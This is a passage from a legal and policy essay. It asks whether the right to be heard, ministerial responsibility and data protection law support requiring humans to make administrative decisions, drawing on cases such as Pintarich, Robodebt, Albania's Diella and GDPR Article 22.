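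Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also rejects a general right to a human in each case. He considers the reasons for such a right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Unlike Huq, he wants people involved, but "before, after, and above the loop", presumably to design the process, deal with challenges and supervise the system. This is close to the institutional reading of the norm.

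### Has a conversational system heard anyone?

Writing in 2020, Huq had in mind tools that sort people by recorded data, and it was easy to say that such a tool hears nobody. That is harder to say of a system that holds a conversation. Suppose the woman appeals and a program phones her. She explains that she can lift a kettle in the morning but not by the afternoon. The program asks how often this happens and whether her doctor has recorded it, then reverses the refusal and sends her its reasons.

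The program did rather well by the practical standards the U.S. Supreme Court set in the New York case. She spoke instead of writing, could adapt her account to the questions, and received reasons for the decision. The program could give her more time than a busy referee would. She also had more of a conversation than Eldridge, who exchanged letters with officials and had no right to meet them before his payments stopped.

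A hearing seems to require at least that the claimant's words can change the decision. Suppose an official listens kindly to a claimant for an hour, then refuses her claim because he has a quota to meet. She wasn't heard in the sense the law cares about, because nothing she said could have made a difference. Someone might object that the program only produces replies that sound attentive. That may be true, but people do this too.

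This is easier to check with software in one respect, because an auditor can run the same claim with and without the remark about the kettle. Nobody can make an official forget a conversation and decide again. Stewart points out that software is at a disadvantage in court, because lawyers can question an official under oath. A conversational system will answer questions about its decision, but its answer may not describe what produced the result.

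Impartiality is a more immediate problem. The justices said that nobody who took part in the original decision should hear the challenge to it. If an agency uses the same program to refuse claims and to hear appeals, an appeal to a second copy is more like returning to the same official than going to a colleague. An agency could use a different system for appeals, although two systems with similar training might share blind spots.

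Engineers and auditors could meet all of these conditions. The Council of Europe's amended data protection convention protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Read literally, this seems to permit a fully automated decision that does take the person's views into account.

That leaves the need to explain and justify our actions, which Mashaw described. A claimant who reports how far she can walk isn't justifying anything, but a mother trying to keep her child, or a man whom the agency accuses of fraud, has to account for what they did. It is reasonable to want that account to reach someone who could have been in the same position. This is close to the distinction in the dignity argument between judging a person and checking whether she meets a condition. So when the right to be heard gives a lasting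 reason for a human listener, that reason seems to come from dignity.

Another lasting reason for a human listener is that some good excuses aren't covered by any rule. Suppose the woman missed an assessment because her neighbour's house was on fire, and the regulations list only illness and bereavement. A capable program could see that the excuse is a good one. But accepting it would add an exception to the rules, and one can doubt whether a program should have that authority even if its judgement is excellent. Huq acknowledges that human discretion at the end of a process can keep the law open to revision, but replies that other institutions can provide this, so it doesn't amount to an individual right to a human decision. That seems correct about the claimant, though the public still has an interest in who makes the exceptions.

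### The right to be heard as a host

The right to be heard is as well established as dignity and much more precise. Judges regularly apply it to ordinary decisions about benefits and licences, and they have spelled out what it involves. People who lose something by an official decision have a direct motive to enforce it, and lawyers know how to argue for it. An advocate who attached the human-authority norm to this right would not need to create a new body to enforce the norm.

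Breaches are also fairly easy to see. A claimant knows whether the agency told her its reasons in advance and whether she had a chance to answer. She will find it harder to know who considered her answer, as Nevada's plan shows, and that is what the new norm would regulate.

The right to be heard is a weak basis for requiring a human listener because courts have mostly justified hearings by their effect on accuracy. On that view, the human becomes unnecessary once software makes as few mistakes. Mashaw's and Allan's reasons would still apply then, but judges have given them less weight, and they call for a human mainly when the state judges someone's conduct. In routine cases, the right requires notice, reasons, evidence and a real chance to change the result. An agency could provide all of these with automated decisions, so an advocate who relied on the right might end up helping to improve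 the automated system.

The right to be heard most clearly supports the case-by-case reading, but only in a limited form. It concerns adverse decisions about particular people, so it gives no reason for an official to examine claims that the software accepts. Even for refusals, the ruling in Eldridge's case suggests that a full hearing can come after the decision. The resulting norm would let software make the first decision and give anyone who objects a hearing before a human. This is much cheaper than having a human decide every case, but it depends on claimants having the energy to appeal, which a sick woman without money may lack.

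The right to be heard gives the institutional reading little support. As Huq notes, American law gives individuals no right to a hearing on legislation or general regulations, even when these suddenly change their situation. Software can turn decisions about individuals into general rules of this kind. A claimant can argue with an official who decides how much weight to give her back pain. But if the agency sets that weight for everyone when it configures the software, her hearing may only establish that the software applied it correctly.

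*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes extending the right to be heard by recognising forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Claimants could then jointly challenge the weight itself. But such a right would be almost as new as the human-authority norm, so it couldn't add much to the norm's authority. It would also give people someone to complain to about the rules without settling which human has to answer for those rules.

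## Does ministerial responsibility require a human decision-maker?

In a parliamentary system, a minister answers for the rules. If the benefits agency's software gives back pain too little weight, members of parliament can ask the minister why. Advocates of the human-authority norm can argue that she cannot properly answer for a refusal if no human made the decision. But ministers have always answered for decisions they did not make, and often for decisions they had never heard of.

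### What it takes to answer for something

In a widely used 2007 definition, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what she did, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. On this definition, an official who publishes a full record of her mistakes isn't accountable if nobody can do anything about them.

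Ministerial responsibility links several relationships of accountability. The official who refuses a claim answers to a manager, the manager answers through senior civil servants to the minister, and the minister answers to parliament, whose members answer to voters. A manager can discipline an official, and a parliament can remove a minister or a whole government.

Software can do some of this, since a program can give reasons and a forum can judge them to be bad. It is less clear that a program can face consequences. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, which works better than disciplining a clerk if the aim is to prevent the same mistake from happening again. But people may also want those who hold power over them to have something of their own at stake. However accurate a program becomes, it has no career or reputation to lose, and it would have something at stake only if it had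 interests of its own.

The convention developed partly because nobody could call the king to account. English lawyers held that the king could do no wrong, so the minister who had advised him answered for the act instead. The Dutch constitution still makes ministers, and not the king, responsible for acts of government. This history is awkward for advocates of human authority because it shows that the convention can supply an answerable person without replacing an apparent decision-maker who cannot answer. It could leave software in place in the same way. The minister's responsibility was more than a fiction because a royal act needed his signature, which he could refuse.

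### Can software stand in for an official?

During the Second World War the British government requisitioned a factory from a company named Carltona. An official had signed the order, and the company objected that the minister had never considered its case. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection in 1943. In the leading judgment, Lord Greene said that no minister could personally carry out so many functions, and that there had no doubt been thousands of requisitions. The case summary *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* quotes his conclusion that the official's decision "is, of course, the decision of the minister". He added that the minister must answer to Parliament for the decision, and for giving important work to anyone too junior to do it.

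Under the Carltona principle, an official's act is in law the minister's act. The official does not receive the power from the minister, as an agent might.

Lord Greene's reasons seem to extend easily to software. A benefits agency with 50,000 claims a year needs help as much as a wartime ministry did, and a minister who can answer for choosing an incompetent official can answer for choosing a bad program. But he had in mind "responsible officials of the department", who can ask for guidance when a case looks odd, refuse an order they believe to be unlawful, and tell a court what they considered. If a program only adds up a pension, the official who runs it still decides, but once the program weighs the evidence itself, it is hard to say which official's act counts as the minister's.

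In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions that belong to the minister, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. The officer doesn't have to look at the claim. The provision suggests that legislators doubted whether Carltona already covered computers, though they might only have been cautious.

The law has required a particular person to make some grave decisions. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the order to detain him, but the court held that the Secretary of State had to consider the case personally, partly because detention without trial is so serious. The ruling interpreted one piece of legislation, but it suggests that the Carltona principle does not apply in much the same cases where dignity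 calls for a human decision.

### The letter that nobody decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered what happens when no human has thought about a decision. A man owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter that he didn't read before it went out. The letter stated that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as a payout figure that included interest.

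Relying on the letter, Joseph Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and eventually refused to waive more than a very small part of the interest.

The court ruled against him by two judges to one. The majority agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive the interest required a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward act expressing it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much, so no decision had been made.

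Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. He compared the letter to a dictated one that a typist gets wrong and the official signs without checking. He argued that if an official's private thoughts could cancel such a letter, an agency could disown anything it had sent. He also thought the majority's definition was quickly becoming outdated because departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static".

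The majority's view that a decision needs a mind, which an advocate of human decisions might welcome, benefited the tax office. Pintarich wanted the machine-generated letter to bind the state, but the state was released from its promise because no human had made the decision. The same reasoning could harm the woman whose disability claim the software refused. If no human considered her claim, perhaps there is no refusal for her to appeal against, and she first has to make the agency decide. A rule that only humans can decide would therefore need a second rule, that an agency may not use its own failure to involve a human as a defence.

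The ruling is also narrower than it sounds, because it concerned one discretionary power and both sides accepted that using the power required a decision. Parliament can avoid the problem by saying in a statute that a computer's output counts as a decision.

### Australian law since Pintarich

In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate inquiry, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) report that by 2024 Australian federal statutes contained 46 provisions allowing a computer to make administrative decisions. Parliament added them one at a time, many without any safeguards.

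The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, now has a standard approach, set out in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). A system needs express legislative authority before it can take an administrative decision, and the bill must nominate a natural person, usually the minister or the head of the agency, who has ultimate responsibility. The law then treats the system's decision as that person's. This puts the Carltona principle into statute, with a program in the official's place. The nominated person need not know about the case. The guidance also lets a bill nominate the agency itself if it has legal personality, which seems inconsistent with requiring a natural person.

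The drafters advise more care where a decision involves judgement, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, went further than earlier laws. As introduced in May, it let the scheme's chief executive use computer programs even where the law called for a discretion, an evaluative judgement or the formation of a state of mind. The majority in Pintarich had thought a decision required a mental process, and the bill in effect let software meet that requirement.

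Brennan and her co-authors, who work at a technology institute in Sydney, knew of no Australian precedent for such explicit permission. They accepted that a program could check whether a name is on a database, but wanted officials to make discretionary decisions unless a program's decision clearly favoured the person. They also objected to the bill's restrictions on access to review. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The disability news service abilityNEWS counted 63 amendments across both houses, and reported that the Greens and some independents still thought the powers over automated decisions too broad.

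Australia has no general law on the subject. The government consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would make transparency, human oversight and rights of review mandatory, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still working on its own safeguards.

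### Who answered?

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded repayment of welfare benefits. Its central mistake was to take a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight. For example, a woman who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when she had earned nothing. The agency then told her she had been overpaid and left her to prove otherwise.

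The scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported that the scheme was unlawful, having heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. By then the state had agreed to cancel or repay more than A$1.7 billion in debts, so the public bore the financial cost.

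Individuals were held to account much less clearly. No minister resigned over Robodebt. The government that had run it lost the 2022 election, but voters had many other reasons to remove it. The commission criticised several former ministers, including Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister and rejected its findings. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct, but some had already left the public service and could no longer face most penalties.

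Former minister Stuart Robert told the commission that he had publicly defended figures he privately doubted, because ministers must support the cabinet's position. The commission did not accept this as an excuse for stating false facts. But his testimony shows that ministerial responsibility is also collective, which can discourage the honest explanation that accountability is supposed to produce.

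The Dutch childcare benefits affair had the opposite political result. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros per family. One of its tools was a self-learning model that scored applications for risk. Officials examined the applications with high scores, but Amnesty International found that those officials received no information about why the model had flagged an application.

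In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and on 15 January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned. The resignation is a weaker example of the convention than it looks, because an election was due two months later anyway. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker, won the election and formed another government. The committee also blamed parliament for passing harsh legislation and the courts for upholding it, so parliament was judging ministers for a failure that was partly its own.

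Albania has gone furthest in giving software a political title. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as the minister who would oversee public procurement and reduce corruption. The presidential decrees appointing the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running this "virtual minister". Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave up his speaking time when Diella addressed parliament, explaining that the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities.

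Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026), the judges found that the decrees did not lay down general rules the court could review and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. They also found that Diella was not a minister but a platform without legal personality that helped to process procurement data, and that using it could not create, transfer or replace a public power.

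Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that, in the judges' view, responsibility always stays with the body or official given the power by law, and using technology does not excuse them from it. The judges also called for human oversight and a clear legal basis wherever AI affects citizens' rights.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that calling Diella a minister was more than a matter of image. They have a point, because the government's website described her as minister of state for AI. The majority protected the principle by deciding that the title meant nothing. That keeps Rama formally answerable, but a voter who believes that an incorruptible machine awards the contracts may not think to ask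 him about them.

### Answering for a system

In Robodebt, the Dutch affair and the Albanian case, inquiries and judges could identify who should answer for the decisions, whether or not a human had considered each one. This is the main objection to requiring human decisions on the ground of ministerial responsibility. A minister can answer for a system that makes 50,000 decisions a year just as she answers for 500 clerks. She can explain why the department adopted it, how often it goes wrong and what she will do about it.

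Automation may even make it easier to hold a minister responsible. Clerks make scattered mistakes for many reasons, and a minister can blame a poorly trained official in a distant office. Robodebt's mistake was a single method of calculation that somebody had approved and that applied to everybody. Parliament could ask whose idea it was, although it took a Royal Commission to find the answer.

An advocate can reply that the minister relies on officials to tell her what happened in a particular case, such as when a member of parliament asks why the agency refused a particular woman. But a program's records, if they are good, might explain the refusal better than a clerk who barely remembers the file, so this reply probably weakens as software improves.

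The other reply is that officials do more than carry out instructions and report on them. They notice that something is wrong, complain and sometimes refuse. In 2014 government lawyers advised that the method behind Robodebt was inconsistent with the law as it stood, and staff who dealt with the debts later raised objections too. Their superiors ignored these warnings, so the presence of humans didn't prevent the harm. But the warnings left a record that helped the commission establish what senior officials had known. A fully automated department would have no staff with a reason to object, or who could later remember having objected. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a related worry, that states will stop needing officials who can refuse an order. This is a reason to keep humans who understand the work, but not necessarily to have a human decide each claim.

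### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a deeper problem than missing records. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she could know what it would do and had enough control over it.
2. A machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour through experience.
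3. Neither its maker nor its operator can then fully predict or control what it does.
4. So for some of its actions, nobody is fairly responsible.

He called this the "responsibility gap", and thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap. If he is right, a minister who takes the blame for a learning system's mistake is apologising for something outside the minister's control.

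One reply is that the person who deploys an unpredictable machine chose to take the risk. The owner of a tiger can't predict whom it will bite, but we blame him for keeping it. This reply works well while such machines are unusual or known to be dangerous, but less well once a department's software performs better than its officials did. Adopting it then looks sensible, and the people it still harms may find nobody at fault.

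A better reply here is that ministerial responsibility doesn't depend on fault. In 1954, after British officials mishandled the sale of farmland at Crichel Down, the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister need not defend an official's act that she disapproved of and knew nothing about, but must still account to Parliament for what went wrong. Because this duty comes with the office, Matthias's argument doesn't stop parliament from demanding an explanation and a remedy, but it does make it harder to say that a minister deserves to lose her job.

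The philosopher John Danaher has questioned whether such gaps in responsibility are always bad. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and he suggests that passing a few of them to machines could spare people blame that does little good. The idea has some appeal for a doctor who has to allocate the last hospital bed, but less for a government, because parliament should examine its reasons for choosing between citizens.

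The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the wrong person. In a 2019 paper she described a "moral crumple zone", in which the human closest to the system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors, and less of it on the design that had left them unprepared.

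A norm that requires an official to sign every refusal could create crumple zones throughout the public service. Brennan and her co-authors describe an Australian tool for assessing older people's care, whose results human assessors have to accept. An angry family meets an assessor who couldn't have decided otherwise. Elish doesn't argue for removing humans from such systems, and defenders of the case-by-case reading can reply that assessors should have the power to overrule the tool. That would be fairer to the assessors, but it would use up most of the time the tool was meant to save.

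Ministers can also become crumple zones, taking the blame for systems they do not control. A minister might resign over software that her predecessor bought, that a private company controls and that nobody in her department can alter. The public sees someone held responsible, but the software stays in use. A resignation is then a poor substitute for the ability to change the system.

### Presidential systems and ministers who don't resign

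Many countries have no ministerial responsibility in this sense. In the United States, cabinet secretaries answer to the president, who can dismiss them, and Congress cannot remove them by a vote of no confidence. Congress can hold hearings, withhold funding and impeach, but in the country's first two centuries the House of Representatives impeached only one cabinet secretary, William Belknap, in 1876. Courts provide much of the oversight that parliaments provide elsewhere, by requiring agencies to give reasons for their decisions.

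American constitutional law contains something similar to the chain from official to minister. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that administrative judges who could cancel patents without review by any superior had too much power for officials whom the president had not appointed with the Senate's consent. The remedy was to let the head of the patent office, who is appointed that way, review their rulings if he chose. An advocate could use *Arthrex* to argue that a politically accountable human must be able to overturn what software decides, but again the case doesn't support a rule that a human must make the initial decision.

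Even where the convention exists, ministers seldom lose their jobs over their departments' mistakes. The British political scientist S. E. Finer found only about twenty such resignations in the century up to 1955. He concluded that a minister usually survived if the prime minister and the party stood by him. Thomas Dugdale, the minister in charge at Crichel Down, became the textbook example of an honourable resignation, although historians have since pointed out that he had also lost the support of his party's backbenchers.

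In Bovens's terms, ministers' duty to explain has survived better than the consequences. This is unsurprising, because the members of parliament who judge a minister mostly belong to her side and don't want to help the opposition. In a 1997 resolution, the House of Commons required ministers to account for their departments' actions and to give accurate information. It expected a minister to offer her resignation if she knowingly misled Parliament, but it set no such expectation for a minister whose department had made a serious mistake.

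A norm of human authority attached to ministerial responsibility would inherit this weakness. Drafters could put "the minister remains responsible" into every bill to make automation acceptable. The Australian guidance comes close to this. The nominated person is legally responsible for decisions she could not have checked, and the nomination itself does not ensure that she knows how the system works.

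### How much could the norm borrow?

Most parliamentary democracies accept that ministers answer for their departments, and several write this into their constitutions. Presidential systems share the broader idea that someone in public office must answer for the use of public power. Governments have also endorsed this idea for weapons, agreeing at the United Nations that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. But ministerial responsibility is a less transferable basis for the human-authority norm than the right to be heard, because its details differ so much between constitutions.

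Ministerial responsibility does better on the question of whether the underlying reason calls for a human. The reason is that someone must be answerable, and more accurate software would not supply that person. That need would remain even if the software became nearly perfect, since citizens could still disagree about the rules it applied. Suppose a program pays disability benefits without error under rules that exclude people with chronic pain. The excluded claimants have no mistake to complain about, but they can want the rules changed, and they need someone in power whom they can persuade or vote out.

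The Albanian dissenters noticed that a minister was missing, but it is much harder to notice one who holds the office and no longer controls the system. Parliament has the standing to investigate and the opposition usually has a motive, so the norm would not need a new enforcer. Auditors and courts can help when a government's majority protects it. Still, Robodebt ran for about four years and the Dutch affair for longer, even though both parliaments were sitting throughout.

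Ministerial responsibility supports the institutional reading of the norm, which requires humans to answer for the rules. It gives very little support to the case-by-case reading, since Carltona arose because nobody expected the minister to decide each case, and later statutes have extended the same treatment to computers. An advocate who wants an official to consider every disability claim would need a different argument.

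But the convention could support a stricter requirement than a name in a statute. A minister can explain a system only if people in her department understand it, and she can promise to fix it only if they can fix it. That would rule out a contract under which only the supplier can alter the eligibility rules, and require the department to keep enough experienced staff to run the scheme while the software is switched off. Members of parliament could check this without technical knowledge by asking the minister to change one rule and seeing how long it takes.

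## What happened where the law already demands a human decision?

Advocates of the human-authority norm can learn from an earlier attempt to attach a similar norm to other law. In 1978, French legislators put a limit on decisions by computer into a law about personal files. European governments later included this limit in data protection law, the rules on how organisations may collect and use information about people. More than forty countries now have some version of the limit.

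### France, 1978

The French law grew out of a scandal over SAFARI, a government project to link the state's records on each citizen through a single identification number, which *Le Monde* revealed in March 1974. The government halted the project and appointed a commission, which saw the growth of social control as a greater danger than the loss of privacy. The National Assembly's *Compte rendu intégral* (1977) records deputies debating the resulting bill that October, with the justice minister, Alain Peyrefitte, answering for the government.

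Under Article 1 of the law, passed in January 1978, computing must serve every citizen and not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties. Article 2 barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's conduct on an automatic profile of their personality. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 let people find out and contest the reasoning that a computer had applied to them.

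This ban on automated decisions was narrower than the unconditional one Kayser-Bril (2019) describes in *Automating Society 2019*. It covered only decisions that judged someone's conduct, so a computer could still calculate a pension. Outside the courts, it applied only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an official could avoid it by consulting one other document.

The drafters cited several commitments, and it is hard to say which mattered most. "Human identity" sounds close to dignity, but French judges did not recognise dignity as a constitutional principle until 1994, so the drafters had little case law to draw on.

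France has since moved towards the institutional reading of the norm. A 2018 law allows fully automatic administrative decisions about individuals, with some exceptions and a right of appeal to a human. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, accepted this provided that agencies do not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the agency's control and approval.

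### What the European drafters invoked

When the European Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990, it adapted the French rule but gave a different reason for it. Its explanatory memorandum argued that powerful institutions deprive a person of "the capacity to influence decision-making processes" if they decide based solely on her "data shadow". This argument is close to the right to be heard.

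The Commission's revised proposal of 1992 defended its rule on automated decisions by warning that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character". A human decision-maker might give it too much weight and so abdicate his own responsibility. This reason resembles the argument from accountability, although it concerns the official and not the minister. It also describes token review quite accurately. Yet the rule applied only when no human took part, so it did not cover an official who deferred to the computer.

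The final directive of 1995 protected people from decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) calls this a qualified right. Governments could allow exceptions for contracts or by law if they protected the person in some other way, such as by letting her express her point of view.

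Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted by the EU in 2016, replaced this rule. It allows solely automated decisions with serious effects only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The preamble presents these safeguards mostly as a matter of fairness and calls for sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination.

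Dignity was a background concern throughout, but the drafters' official reasons were mainly influence, responsibility and fairness, and the GDPR's articles mention human dignity only in a provision on employment. A 2010 Council of Europe recommendation, on which the Commission drew, warned that profiling without safeguards could severely damage human dignity. Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology law, argued in 2017 that Europeans created a right to a human in the loop to protect dignity, whereas American lawmakers saw automation as a way to make decisions fair and objective. Her account of Europe may well describe the culture in which the drafters worked.

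Basing the norm of human authority on fairness was risky. Celeste and De Gregorio observe in *Digital Humanism* that automated systems can in principle be more accurate, fast and fair than people, which seems to conflict with the EU's restrictions. The fairness argument no longer holds once software is less biased than the officials it replaces. The reason given in 1990 would still apply, because even an accurate decision can leave a person with no influence over it.

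### How far the rule has spread

The GDPR applies in 30 countries, and the United Kingdom has kept a modified version. Argentina, Brazil, China, Ecuador, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, Uganda and Uruguay have comparable rules, which brings the total to at least 45. That is nearly a quarter of the world's states, short of the one third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. But the count includes some very weak versions of these rules.

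Argentina's law of 2000 closely follows the French wording, including its limit to judgements of human conduct, but applies only to courts and public authorities. In Ghana and Uganda, which followed a British law of 1998, a person has to write to an organisation to require it not to make decisions about her by automatic means alone. Few people are likely to do this, since they would have to know in advance that a computer was going to assess them.

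The rule on automated decisions probably spread more because of trade than because of its own appeal. The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it considers inadequate, so governments have had a commercial reason to copy European data protection law as a package, in which this rule is one article among dozens. Copying the rule was not strictly necessary, since the Commission accepted Japan's protection as adequate in 2019 although Japanese law contained no such rule.

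The norm spread widely with its host law, but this persuaded few governments that humans should decide. A government with a reason to object to that article could remove the requirement for a human decision and keep the rest.

### Brazil and China

Brazil dropped its requirement for human review of automated decisions in 2019. Its data protection law of August 2018 had entitled people to ask for a review "by a natural person" of decisions taken solely by automated means. An interim measure deleted those words that December. Congress then restored a softer version that let the regulator take account of a company's size and the volume of data it handled. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that version in July 2019, and Congress did not override him.

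The official reasons for the veto were that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would reduce the supply of credit, affecting inflation and monetary policy. The last claim seems exaggerated, because only people who asked would have received a review. Brazilians can still request a review, but nothing in the remaining text prevents a company from having another program do it.

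The Brazilian version has some value. If a bank's software has confused two customers with the same name, a second program that checks the records could correct the mistake as well as a clerk could. Someone who values review for its accuracy has no strong reason to insist on a human reviewer. Bolsonaro's opponents needed a reason that did not depend on accuracy, and the law contained no obvious one.

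China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people more rights on paper. Under Article 24, if an automated decision significantly affects someone's interests, that person may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The article also requires fair results and forbids companies from offering customers unreasonably different prices.

Chinese legislators justified the law as a whole by the constitution's protection of human rights and personal dignity. They justified the rule on automated decisions largely by a common complaint about online platforms, which used people's data to charge loyal customers more than new ones. A shopper who discovers that her hotel room costs more than her friend's can easily see what is wrong, but a fairer algorithm would satisfy her just as well as a human decision.

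This resembles the localisation that Acharya describes. The European drafters worried about powerful institutions in general, including the state. The Chinese law covers state bodies too, but its best-known targets are private platforms. The right to refuse doesn't specify who must then decide or require the new decision to differ.

### Credit scores at the EU's highest court

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, 45 years after the French law. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA answered only in general terms. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

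The judges saw that this would leave a gap, because the bank could not explain the score and the rule would not cover the agency that could. They held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. They also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

In February 2025 the same court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit assessor, whose automated assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal details would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must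 give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

The rulings mostly help people find out what happened and object to it, so they are closer to the right to be heard than to a rule about who decides. The woman with the disability claim would benefit if her agency bought its assessments from a private company, because the agency could no longer use its supplier as an excuse. She might still receive a correct automated refusal if a law authorised it.

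### Recent changes in Britain, the EU and California

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rule. In 2021 a taskforce of Conservative members of parliament recommended abolishing Article 22, partly because of the cost of keeping people involved. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead keeps a strict rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, and otherwise lets organisations automate serious decisions on most legal grounds. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

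The Act defines a solely automated decision more helpfully than the GDPR does, as one with "no meaningful human involvement". But it also lets the Secretary of State specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a government that wanted to clear a backlog could approve fairly minimal review.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The article's exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract currently applies only if the company couldn't reasonably manage without one. The Commission wanted it to apply even if a human could have taken the decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights organisations, reports that national governments deleted this change from their first compromise text and left Article 22 as it was.

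The governments agreed on their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the position's main changes and mentions no change to Article 22. Talks can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position, so the Commission's idea could still return.

Changes elsewhere in the GDPR could matter just as much, because Article 22 depends on the definition of personal data. White reports that the Council kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a name. However, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), which relies on the campaign group noyb, reports that such data would regularly fall outside the GDPR. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes a narrower effect, in which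 the same data may be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient that cannot identify anyone. On either account, a norm attached to data protection law can end up covering less when lawmakers change that law for unrelated reasons.

California has adopted a stricter rule for decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), it applies when an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system for such a decision. A human must corroborate the output, using the information behind it or other evidence such as personnel records and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, the employer can't use it. The employer must give the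 employee written notice, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

"Primarily" closes much of the gap that "solely" leaves, because an employer cannot escape the law by adding a human signature. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) stresses that the human can't merely approve the output. But the reviewer may rely on the same information as the software. If a warehouse system mistakenly records that a worker missed three shifts, a manager who checks the system's attendance log will find the same mistake there.

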